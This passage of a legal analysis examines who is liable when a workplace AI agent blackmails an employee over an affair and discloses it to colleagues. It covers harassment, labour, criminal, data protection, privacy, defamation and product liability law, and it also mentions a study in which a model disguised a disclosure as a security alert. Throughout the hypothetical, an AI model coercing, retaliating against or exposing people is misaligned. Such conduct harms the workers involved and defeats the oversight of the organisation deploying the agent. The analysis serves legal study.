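| Customer or other outsider | If the employer was negligent, in most federal circuits; in the Sixth Circuit, only if it intended the harassment |

The rules on harassment by supervisors come from two 1998 Supreme Court decisions, *Faragher v City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v Ellerth*. Kimberly Ellerth's boss hinted that he could make her working life difficult, but he never carried out his threats. When threats are not carried out, the employer can escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. If the procedure required Dana to complain by email, she would have a good reason for not using it, because the agent threatening her could read the email.

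The Supreme Court later held, in *Vance v Ball State University* (2013), that a supervisor is someone the employer has empowered to take tangible action against the victim. An AI agent that can cut an employee's hours or dismiss her has the powers of a supervisor. If it used them, a court would hardly need to classify the agent, since dismissals and demotions are official acts of the company whoever carries them out. Dana's agent could only read and write, so it most resembles a co-worker, and she would need to prove that her employer was negligent.

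But the comparison with a co-worker may fail for the same reason that vicarious liability does. Readler explains that an employer takes on a co-worker's wrongful intent because the co-worker is its legal agent, having agreed to act on its behalf and under its control. Software cannot agree to anything, and in law it has no intent for the employer to take on.

Dorothy Bivens sold cleaning products for Zep in Detroit. A client who managed a motel locked his office door behind her and asked her for a date. She refused and told her supervisor, who reassigned the client. Zep later cut 23 jobs, including hers, and she sued. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that Zep was not liable for the client's harassment. The client was not Zep's agent, so Zep could be liable only if it had wanted the harassment to happen or was "substantially certain" that it would.

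Norton Rose Fulbright's *Employer intent now governs employer liability for client harassment* lists six other circuits that apply some form of negligence test to harassment by customers. An employer in the Sixth Circuit would try to extend *Bivens* to AI, arguing that software is legally neither an employee nor an agent. Dana could answer that Zep had no control over the motel manager, whereas her employer could change the AI agent's permissions at any time. That distinction is sensible, but it does not establish the intent that *Bivens* requires.

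Under *Bivens*, therefore, whether the employer was warned matters more than how the agent is classified. Readler relied on *Dunn v Washington County Hospital* (2005), where a hospital did nothing despite knowing that a doctor made life miserable for women. An employer that reads Dana's complaint and leaves the agent running may likewise be substantially certain that the threats will continue.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has become less helpful to workers on this subject. It had long held that an employer is liable when an outsider harasses an employee if the employer was negligent, but the court in *Bivens* declined to follow its regulation. On 22 January 2026 the commissioners voted two to one to rescind the agency's 2024 guidance on harassment, as Paretti reports in *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment*,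 and they did so without the usual period for public comment, according to Michigan Public (2026). One of the chair's reasons, according to CWC's *EEOC Rescinds Guidance On Workplace Harassment* (2026), was that Title VII lets the agency issue only procedural rules. The vote did not change the statute or the Supreme Court's decisions, so workers can still sue on them, but they have lost an official document to cite.

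### Mobley v Workday

The American discrimination case that has gone furthest towards making a software supplier answerable to individual workers is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. His case depends on the argument that a company that performs part of the hiring process may itself be liable, because Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of the employer (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

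In July 2024, Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact claims concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. In her view, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She also saw no distinction in the statutes between delegating a job to an automated agent and delegating it to a live human.

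The case then grew in May 2025, when Lin allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026, in another decision on a motion to dismiss, Lin also let claims under California's own discrimination statute continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, Fellows (2026) still treated supplier liability as undecided in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.

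The employers' alleged agent is Workday itself, although the law firm FKKS writes that the company's AI tools could function as the agent. If the theory succeeds, Dana could use it against a supplier, but not to hold her employer liable for the software's threats.

Chang thinks the agency theory is sound even though employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its decisions. Agency requires the employer to control the agent, and Chang argues that an employer keeps a right of control if it can end the contract, switch off features, audit the results or override a decision. Employers have the same powers over most workplace AI agents.

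Even so, Dana would struggle to apply *Mobley* to a threat. Workday rejected Mobley while carrying out the task the employers had given it, but nobody gave Dana's supplier the task of influencing her through her private life. Chang also distinguishes suppliers that take part in decisions about workers from those that only provide a tool, and a program for handling correspondence is closer to a tool.

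*Mobley* also involves a different kind of discrimination claim. Disparate impact suits a system that sorts millions of people, because the claimant can compare rejection rates between groups. A single message to one manager allows no such comparison. If an agent threatened mainly women across hundreds of offices, the statistics might support a claim, but few victims would know about the others. *Mobley* is therefore more useful to an employee who lost a promotion because of an agent-written appraisal than to one whom an agent blackmailed.

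### Coercion of workers who organise

In the United States, section 8(a)(1) of the *National Labor Relations Act* forbids an employer to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The ban does not depend on sex, race or any other such characteristic. In *NLRB v Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Act protected seven workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

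The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, asks whether the employer's conduct would reasonably tend to coerce employees, and does not generally require a bad motive. In *NLRB v Burnup & Sims* (1964), an employer dismissed two union organisers because it honestly but wrongly believed that they had threatened to use dynamite. The Supreme Court held that its good faith was no defence. Suppose warehouse staff discuss in a group chat how to get an agent removed, and the agent warns one of them that it will reveal his debts if they continue. The message would tend to coerce him even if no human intended it. He would not need to prove that anyone meant to frighten him, but the Board would still have to attribute the message to the employer.

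Dana could not use this law, because the Act excludes supervisors and managers. A covered worker would file a charge with the Board rather than sue. The Board can order the employer to stop, reinstate him and make up lost pay, but it does not award damages for distress. In a 2022 memorandum, the Board's general counsel proposed stricter treatment of electronic monitoring and automated management. A successor withdrew it in February 2025, so the statute and the earlier cases still apply.

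British law on union activity depends more on motive. A worker who claims that an employer mistreated him to deter union activity must show that deterrence was the employer's sole or main purpose. That is hard to show when an agent makes a threat nobody planned, unless a manager later adopts the threat.

### Retaliation against a worker who reports the agent

A worker who reports an AI agent may face retaliation from a manager who resents the complaint, or from the agent itself. The law deals much better with retaliation by a manager, but her protection also depends on what she reported. Title VII protects an employee who reasonably complains of discrimination. If she complained only that the agent reads too much mail, she would need another statute, such as California's law protecting employees who report suspected violations of law. Federal safety law protects complaints about hazards,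 but the worker must normally file a complaint with the Labor Department within 30 days and cannot sue privately.

In Britain, the Equality Act prohibits victimisation, which means treating someone badly because she has complained of discrimination or helped somebody else do so. Whistleblowing law covers a wider range of reports, including those about suspected crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. The worker must reasonably believe her report is in the public interest. CIPD notes that reporting sexual harassment can qualify. Dana's report would have a good chance of qualifying if she explained that the agent could do the same to everyone whose mail it read. Her employer would then have to show why it treated her badly, which is hard without records.

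Retaliation by the agent is harder to fit into these laws, because liability under them depends on why someone acted. An agent might read an employee's complaint about it and then write her a poor appraisal. Her manager, knowing nothing of this, might rely on the appraisal and dismiss her. In a similar situation between humans, the US Supreme Court held in *Staub v Proctor Hospital* (2011) that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor manipulates an innocent decision-maker, but only if the supervisor intended the harm.

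The UK Supreme Court reached a comparable result in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019). Kam Jhuti had reported suspected breaches of the rules on customer incentives. Her line manager responded by falsely portraying her as a poor performer, and another manager dismissed her in good faith. The court held that the real reason for her dismissal was the whistleblowing. It limited its ruling to cases where someone above the employee in the hierarchy hides the true reason. An agent that writes appraisals does part of a line manager's job, so a tribunal could extend *Jhuti* to it fairly easily, though it would have to find that software had a "reason" for what it wrote.

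EU law gives a worker a clearer right to report. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblowing directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. If she suffers a detriment after such a report, the employer must prove that it had a different reason. This protection covers only breaches of the Act's rules, however, and many of the duties for high-risk workplace systems do not apply until December 2027.

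### The EU's ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers AI systems whether or not they count as high-risk. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits the sale or use of a system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

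The distortion can be "the objective, or the effect" of the techniques. According to a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. The article is therefore unusually relevant to an agent whose threats nobody expected. The word "purposefully" still causes difficulty, because it describes the manipulation itself. A regulator could argue that the agent selected the affair to change Dana's mind, and that this is purpose enough. The company would reply that software has no purposes, and that a technique nobody designed is not purposeful. That reading would make the reference to effects mean much less.

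Blackmail also differs from the manipulation that the article is mainly aimed at. Dana knew exactly what the agent was threatening and what it wanted, so it pressured her without misleading her about the facts. An agent that disguised a disclosure as an automated security alert, as Claude Sonnet 3.6 once did in Anthropic's study, would fit the word "deceptive" much better.

Dana's case is also weaker because she refused to give in. The article requires a decision that she would not otherwise have made, and she kept to her plan. Her lawyers might point to her resignation, but she resigned because of the harm, and the agent had not been trying to make her leave. A regulator could also argue that the system was likely to make other employees give in.

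For a large company, the fine for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of the money goes to the victim. As with the Act's other duties, Dana would have to rely on national law to claim damages for a breach, but a regulator's finding against the system would be valuable evidence.

### Blackmail as a crime

An English court could not convict anyone of blackmail on the agent's message alone, although most people would call the message blackmail. Section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The offence therefore depends on a person's aims and beliefs. The agent cannot be a defendant,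 and its operators did not know about the demand. Slaughter and May report that the Taskforce takes a similar view of deceit in civil law, which it thinks requires a person who knew that a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Blackmail in English law is also narrower than in everyday use, because the gain or loss must be in money or other property. A human clerk who threatened Dana to keep his post might be trying to keep his wages, but an AI agent has none. Even a manager who demanded that she drop her plan might fall outside section 21 unless money or property was at stake. Other legal systems have offences that better fit such a demand. The *Model Penal Code*, an American template that many states have drawn on, treats a threat to expose a secret as criminal coercion if it is made to unlawfully restrict someone's freedom of action. Germany's offence of coercion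 also covers threats that force a person to do or not do something. Both offences still require a human with the necessary intent.

A manager who discovers the threat can supply what is missing, though knowledge alone may not be enough. There are three quite different things he might do:

- He sees that Dana's plan would embarrass his department, and he tells the agent to repeat the message. He is now making the demand himself through a tool. English law has long treated a person who commits a crime through an innocent intermediary as the principal offender.
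- He says nothing but leaves the agent running because he hopes she will give in. A prosecutor would argue that he has adopted the threat. He would answer that criminal law rarely punishes an omission, and that he cannot be an accomplice because the agent committed no crime for him to assist. His power to stop the agent makes this defence less attractive, but it might succeed.
- He reads the message, thinks it is a malfunction and forgets to report it. This is poor management and possibly negligence, but he has not committed blackmail.

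The *Protection from Harassment Act* creates a criminal offence as well as a civil claim. The offence may be easier to prove against a manager who keeps the threats going, because it does not require an aim of gaining property and it covers a person who ought to know that their course of conduct amounts to harassment. The prosecutor would still have to show that the manager pursued the conduct and did not merely fail to stop it.

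In a civil case, the manager's silence is much more damaging to the employer. FKKS point out that under American agency law, a principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. The doctrine is an awkward fit when the actor is software, but a court could apply the same reasoning to an employer that learned of the threat and welcomed the result. The agent's log would show when the manager opened the message, and the employer's access records would show how long he then left the agent's permissions unchanged.

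## Reading and disclosing staff messages

Data protection law may give Dana her best claim over the disclosure. She does not have to show that anyone meant to threaten her, or that the threat related to her sex. She can be compensated for distress even if it did not make her ill. Once she proves that an unlawful use of her data harmed her, the employer has to prove that it was not responsible. The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain kept a very similar version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. English courts may consider decisions that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made since the end of 2020, but they do not have to follow them.

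### From Dana's mailbox to her colleagues

Article 35 requires the employer to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a new way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Giving an agent access to all staff mail almost certainly meets that test, and an old assessment of the email system would probably not be enough. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), a commentary on advice from Spain's data protection regulator, notes that adding an agent to a process often changes the processing enough to require reassessing compliance. Even if the employer skipped the assessment, Dana still has to show that a proper one would have led the employer to restrict the agent.

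The employer then needs a lawful basis for letting the agent read Dana's mail. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Most employers would rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the reading be necessary for a legitimate purpose and that the employee's interests not outweigh that purpose. Handling correspondence is a legitimate purpose, but the agent does not need to read Dana's messages to her lover to answer customers. The employer would have the same difficulty with data minimisation, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires.

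The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, took a similar position in a January 2026 report on AI agents. One of its examples of a poorly implemented agent is a system connected to databases it does not need for its tasks. The report carries limited legal weight because, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out, the regulator did not intend it as guidance.

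Article 9 applies when the agent works out that Dana is having an affair. It gives special protection to data about a person's sex life, and an inference can be enough. In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the name of someone's partner falls under Article 9 if it indirectly reveals their sexual orientation. The same reasoning should cover an affair that software deduces from hotel bookings and affectionate messages. The employer cannot rely on legitimate interests here, or on any of Article 9's own exceptions, such as explicit consent and certain duties under employment law.

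In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Article 9 can apply whether or not a company was trying to obtain sensitive data, so an employer may not escape it by saying that it never looked for any. If a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item makes the processing unlawful unless an exception applies. Taken literally, this rule would make almost any searchable archive of staff mail unlawful, so courts may relax it for employers that only store the mail. An employer will find it harder to defend an agent that analyses what the messages mean.

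The threat breaches the principle of purpose limitation. An employer must specify why it collects data and may not use the data for an incompatible purpose. Pressuring Dana to drop her plan is incompatible with any purpose her employer could have declared. A very broad purpose, such as "supporting business activities", would not help much, since the ICO warns against purposes so broad that they allow open-ended tasks. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* shows why employers are tempted to define purposes broadly. A single instruction to reschedule client meetings can lead an agent to open calendars, query several systems and write to outsiders, with no human decision at any step.

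Finally, the message to her colleagues is a failure of confidentiality. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk. Badin's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* describes the "Rule of 2" that the AEPD, the Spanish regulator, recommends for agents. Under this rule, an agent should not combine uncontrolled input, sensitive data and the power to act by itself. Dana's agent combined all three, because it took in mail from anyone, could read intimate messages and could send its own without approval. Requiring approval would have removed its power to act by itself.

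The disclosure is probably also a "personal data breach". If so, the employer must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Dana's lover is one of those people and has the same right to claim, even if they don't work there.

### Controllers and processors

Dana's employer is the controller, because it decided to use the agent and chose its purpose. A supplier that runs the agent on its own servers is normally a processor, and needs a contract that binds it to the employer's instructions. A developer whose model receives the mail over the internet is usually a further processor under the supplier. If the employer runs the model on its own machines and the developer never receives the mail, the developer is neither a controller nor a processor.

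An agent that departs from its instructions does not replace the employer as data controller, because a controller has to be a person or an organisation. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the AEPD's view that the agent may carry out the operations, but the organisation that deploys it and decides its purposes is legally responsible for them. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) quotes the British regulator making the same point, that an AI system's agency does not remove an organisation's responsibility for the data.

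Suppliers can become controllers, however. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. How this applies to a supplier depends on what its staff decided:

- The supplier copies Dana's mail to train its next product, which the employer never agreed to. It has chosen a purpose of its own and is the controller of that copy.
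- It releases an update that lets the agent search mailboxes the employer had excluded. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats the choice of which data to use as one for the controller. Dana can therefore argue that the supplier has become one. Even if she is wrong, the supplier is liable as a processor that went outside its instructions.
- Its agent malfunctions and threatens Dana. Nobody at the supplier decided anything about her data, so it remains a processor. Dana would have to show that it breached a duty the GDPR places on processors, such as the duty of security.

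The limit that the CJEU set in *Case C-683/21* (2023) would not help Dana's employer if the supplier did what its contract required and the agent still threatened Dana. The case arose from a Lithuanian health authority's plans for a mobile app. As Ravia and Hammer summarise it, a regulator cannot fine a controller for what its processor did for the processor's own purposes, against instructions, or in a way the controller cannot be taken to have accepted. Dana's employer never accepted blackmail, but the limit concerns fines and assumes that another organisation acted outside the controller's wishes.

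### What Dana must prove for compensation

Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the GDPR. Dana must prove the breach, the damage and a causal link between them. This right is useful because EU product liability law does not compensate a loss of privacy as such.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts may not require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to predict people's political sympathies from social and demographic data, and had calculated that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. The postal service had not passed this on to anyone, but the man was offended and claimed €1,000 for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure.

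An agent's undisclosed conclusion about Dana's private life is much like the post office's prediction about the man's politics. She could claim for that conclusion even if the agent had never used it, provided she could prove that it distressed her, but she would probably never have found out about it.

The disclosure is much easier to prove. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The Court of Justice held that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves that the breach caused them. English law has moved in the same direction. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), police officers sued because a pension administrator had posted their benefit statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that such claims need not reach a threshold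 of seriousness, although a fear of misuse must be well founded.

Dana can also claim for her depression and lost earnings. Foreseeability is the main obstacle to her negligence claim, but Article 82 does not expressly require it. An English court might still refuse compensation for consequences it considers too remote. The employer would again blame the strain of the affair, or argue that her colleagues already knew.

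Awards for distress alone may be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had lost control of their data when outsiders harvested it from Facebook. The CJEU does not allow courts to raise an award as punishment or because the controller broke several rules at once. Dana should recover much more, because she suffered much more than a loss of control. But a worker whom an agent only frightened might spend more on a lawsuit than it brings in.

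### Can the employer blame its software?

Article 82(3) exempts a controller that can prove it bears no responsibility at all for what caused the damage. The leading decision on controllers that blame someone else is the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024). A German lawyer had told juris, which runs a legal database, to stop using his data for marketing, but he still received three advertising leaflets. The company answered that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions.

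The CJEU held that this was not enough. A controller must make sure its staff apply its instructions correctly. If a member of staff causes a breach, the controller avoids liability only by proving that the damage had no causal link with any breach of its own duties, including the data protection principles in Article 5 and the duty of security in Article 32. The court reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect.

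An employer would probably weaken its own case by arguing that the ruling does not cover software. The court did rely on Article 29, which concerns "any person" acting under the controller's authority, and on Article 32(4), which concerns "any natural person", and an AI agent is neither. But if there is no other person to blame, the agent's processing is the employer's own. The court's concern about the right to compensation also applies equally when an employer blames a program.

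It is less certain what a careful employer would have to prove. Using Dana's affair against her breached Article 5 and harmed her. On a strict reading of *juris*, the employer could therefore never qualify for the exemption, however good its precautions. But the same judgment describes Article 82 as basing liability on presumed fault, and a presumption that nobody can rebut would amount to strict liability.

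The employer would probably cite *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), in which hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. The Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. An AI agent is not much like a hacker, because the employer chose it, gave it access to the mailboxes and told it to write to staff. The comparison would be closer if an outsider took control of the agent through instructions hidden in an email. The court has not yet decided a case about an agent, but Dana has the stronger argument under the existing decisions.

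An employee may be better off if an AI agent discloses her messages than if a human clerk does. A human employee who takes data for his own ends can become a data controller himself, as the trial judge held of Skelton in the Morrisons case, and the employer can then argue that he alone was responsible for what he did with it. Software cannot be a controller, so the employer cannot make that argument about an AI agent.

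A regulator could also fine the employer, but only for an intentional or negligent breach. SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* explains that the employer can be fined even if its managers didn't know about the breach, because a company is responsible for anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf.

### When an employer may monitor messages

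The European Court of Human Rights has set separate limits on reading staff messages, and they bind Britain as well as the EU's members. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a sales engineer had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him for private use of its equipment. The court held by eleven votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life, and said that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

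The judgment lists what national courts should examine:

| Question | Dana's employer |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give clear notice of the monitoring in advance? | A general IT policy probably does not tell staff that an agent interprets their mail |
| How far did the monitoring go? | The agent read the content of every message, with no limit in time |
| Did the employer have legitimate reasons? | Yes for business mail, but it needs weightier reasons to read content |
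| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | Probably: access to shared or customer-facing mailboxes |
| What were the consequences, and did the results serve the stated aim? | A threat and a disclosure, which served no stated aim |
| Were there adequate safeguards? | Nothing stopped the agent from opening or using private messages |

Dana's employer does badly on nearly every point. It could argue that sorting mail is not monitoring, and that no manager read her messages. That argument is fair while the agent only sorts mail, but much weaker once the agent has used her messages against her.

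The convention binds states, so Dana could not sue a private employer in the Strasbourg court. She would cite *Bărbulescu* in a national court to help show that the reading was unnecessary under the GDPR or that her dismissal was unfair. In England she could also claim for misuse of private information, a tort that protects people's reasonable expectation of privacy. The Supreme Court treated extramarital sex as private in *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016). But the High Court held in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) that a company does not misuse private information by failing to keep hackers out, so Dana would need to persuade the judge that her employer had used the information through its own system.

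### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EU governments agreed their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament agrees its own position, so the current law still applies.

Two of the changes would help employers justify letting an agent read mail. The privacy campaign group noyb says in its statement *AI* (2026) that the governments' text would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". The group says this would let AI companies do almost anything with personal data. This overstates the effect in Dana's case, because a lawful basis for reading her mail would not by itself make it lawful to threaten her or to tell her colleagues.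 The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the governments also support an exception, with added safeguards, for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. Depending on its final wording, this exception could weaken her argument under Article 9.

A change to the rules on access requests could harm Dana more. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their data, which should include much of what the agent recorded about her. She does not currently have to give a reason for her request. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a dental patient could demand his records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

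*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the platform's systems affected their work, and in 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber to disclose specified data. Under the amendments, a company could object to such a request on the ground that the worker was really gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The institute is a trade union body and opposes the change, but its concern is well founded, because an employee who suspects an AI agent of mistreating her has little evidence before she sues other than what an access request provides.

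Britain has taken a smaller step. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that an organisation answering a request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). Courts must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant, unlike the January report.

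### American privacy law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and federal law largely allows employers to read email on their own systems. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids intentional access to stored messages without authority, but exempts whoever provides the service. In *Fraser v Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), an insurer searched its server for a salesman's messages because it suspected him of disloyalty. A federal appeals court held that the Act allowed this because the messages were on the insurer's own system.

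The Act does not prevent most employers from disclosing the messages either. In *Andersen Consulting v UOP* (1998), a company gave the *Wall Street Journal* emails that its consultants had sent on its internal system. The court dismissed the consultants' claim because the Act's ban on disclosure covers only those who provide a service to the public.

Employers have less freedom to read messages in personal accounts. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v Warrior Fitness* (2008), a gym owner read a former employee's private webmail using a password he had left saved on a work computer, and the court held that she had broken the Act. An agent that finds Dana's password in a browser could do the same. But the Act requires intentional access, and her employer would argue that nobody there intended the agent to read her messages.

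The Wiretap Act applies when someone intercepts a message in transit. The interception is usually lawful if one party consents, and many employers obtain that consent through a policy that staff sign. California law requires everyone in a confidential communication to consent to recording or eavesdropping. In *Ambriz v Google* (2025), a federal judge let callers to several companies pursue Google under that law, because its call-centre AI allegedly could use their conversations for Google's own purposes. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose contract allows it to learn from customers' mail.

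Most states also recognise two privacy torts that might help Dana. The first, intrusion upon seclusion, covers an intentional and highly offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs. Work email is a poor basis for such a claim. In *Smyth v Pillsbury* (1996), a federal judge in Pennsylvania found that an employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages to his supervisor, even though the company had allegedly promised not to use employees' emails against them.

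Public disclosure of private facts looks more promising because it does not matter that the affair was real. However, the disclosure must normally reach the public at large, and Dana's agent told only her colleagues. In *Miller v Motorola* (1990), an employee complained that her employer had told her co-workers about her mastectomy. The Illinois court held that disclosure to a small group can be enough if the victim has a special relationship with them, and that this could include co-workers. Other states require wider publicity, and New York recognises neither tort.

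California comes closest to the European approach. Since January 2023, its Consumer Privacy Act has given the staff of larger businesses the right to see, correct and delete their data. A business may use personal data only as far as reasonably necessary and proportionate. Sensitive data includes information about a person's sex life and the content of messages not intended for the business.

Dana could not sue for most breaches of that Act. It allows private claims only over certain security failures that expose listed kinds of data, such as social security numbers and medical information, and the list does not include information about an affair. She could complain to the state's privacy agency, which can fine the employer but cannot award her damages. She might have a stronger claim under the privacy right in California's constitution, which she can enforce against private companies, but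 she would have to prove a serious invasion of privacy.

### If the accusation is false

Dana's affair was real, so she cannot sue for defamation over it. Suppose instead that the agent misreads her expense claims and tells the finance team that she stole from the company. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) explains that a claimant in England must show that the statement referred to her, reached a third party, and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. An accusation of theft sent to the people who decide on her promotion could well cause that harm, even if only five of them read it.

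She must also show that the defendant published the statement. In its final statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce dropped an earlier distinction between primary and secondary publishers. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce now treats anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication as a publisher. A company is more likely to count as a publisher if it reviews the AI's output before publication, or deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

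Dana's employer did neither, but it did give the agent authority to write to staff, and she can argue that this authorised the messages. The employer would reply that it authorised correspondence but not an accusation of theft. That reply is not very convincing, because a newspaper is liable for a false article even if its owner never read it. An attentive manager would probably have stopped the message, but if a manager had approved it, the employer's part in publishing it would be indisputable.

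The developer is a much less likely defendant. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the Taskforce contrasts a commercial publisher that uses AI to write for its website with a developer whose only involvement in the publication was licensing its model. A supplier falls somewhere between them, depending on how much control it keeps over what the agent sends.

The employer's best defence is qualified privilege, which protects honest statements to people with a legitimate interest in hearing them. A report of suspected theft to the finance director would normally qualify, but the same report to the whole office would not. A claimant can defeat the privilege by proving malice, meaning that the defendant did not believe the statement or had an improper motive. Courts have always looked for malice in a person's mind, so Dana may be unable to prove malice if no human knew about the message.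 The employer would then be better protected than if a spiteful manager had written the same words.

American defamation law requires some fault by the defendant, and most states require at least negligence when the plaintiff is a private person like Dana. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, in part because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. Dana's colleagues would have less reason to doubt an accusation that came from the company's own system and cited her expense records.

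In Europe she could add a data protection claim, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. For that claim she does not have to prove malice or serious harm to her reputation. In England she would also have six years to bring it, whereas she must normally sue for defamation within one year.

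## When the developer or supplier is liable for a defective agent

Dana may want to sue the companies that made the agent, particularly if her employer took reasonable care, has no money or is protected by workers' compensation law. She could claim negligence, or she could claim that they sold a defective product, which would not require her to prove carelessness. The European Union's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) gives her the best chance because it expressly treats software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive on which British law is still based.

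### Which agents the new EU rules cover

The directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date from 9 December in the originally published text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Agents that reached the EU market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. If Dana's agent threatened her in 2026, she cannot use the new rules.

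Many older agents will come under the new rules later, because a substantial modification turns a product into a new one. Recital 40 applies this to software updates and to an AI system's continuous learning. Suppose a supplier sold an agent in 2025 that only sorted mail, and an update in 2027 lets it send messages. The update changes what the product does and creates a new hazard, so it is probably substantial unless the supplier foresaw the change in its first risk assessment. Replacing the underlying model is a harder case because the agent still does the same job. Dana would have to show that the new model changed the agent's performance in a way the supplier had not foreseen, and that it made the agent more dangerous.

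It is also unclear when a cloud service sold continuously since 2025 counts as having reached the market. EU product law usually uses the date each individual item reached the market, not the date the product line did. An employee whose company first subscribed in 2027 could argue that the company's agent is a new product, but dating items individually was designed for physical goods.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other states had drafts. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven states had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

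Under *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994), a worker cannot enforce the directive against a private company if her country misses the deadline for transposing it. A court would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it could, and she might also be able to claim against the state for the delay.

### What Dana can claim for, and from whom

Suppose Dana works in an EU country that has passed the new law, and the agent came on the market in 2027. Article 5 entitles any natural person to compensation for damage caused by a defective product. Dana could claim under it even though her employer bought the agent and she never used it herself.

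Her depression counts as damage under Article 6, which covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Recital 21 describes this as a certified condition that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. She can recover the cost of therapy and the pay she lost through illness, plus compensation for suffering if national law allows it.

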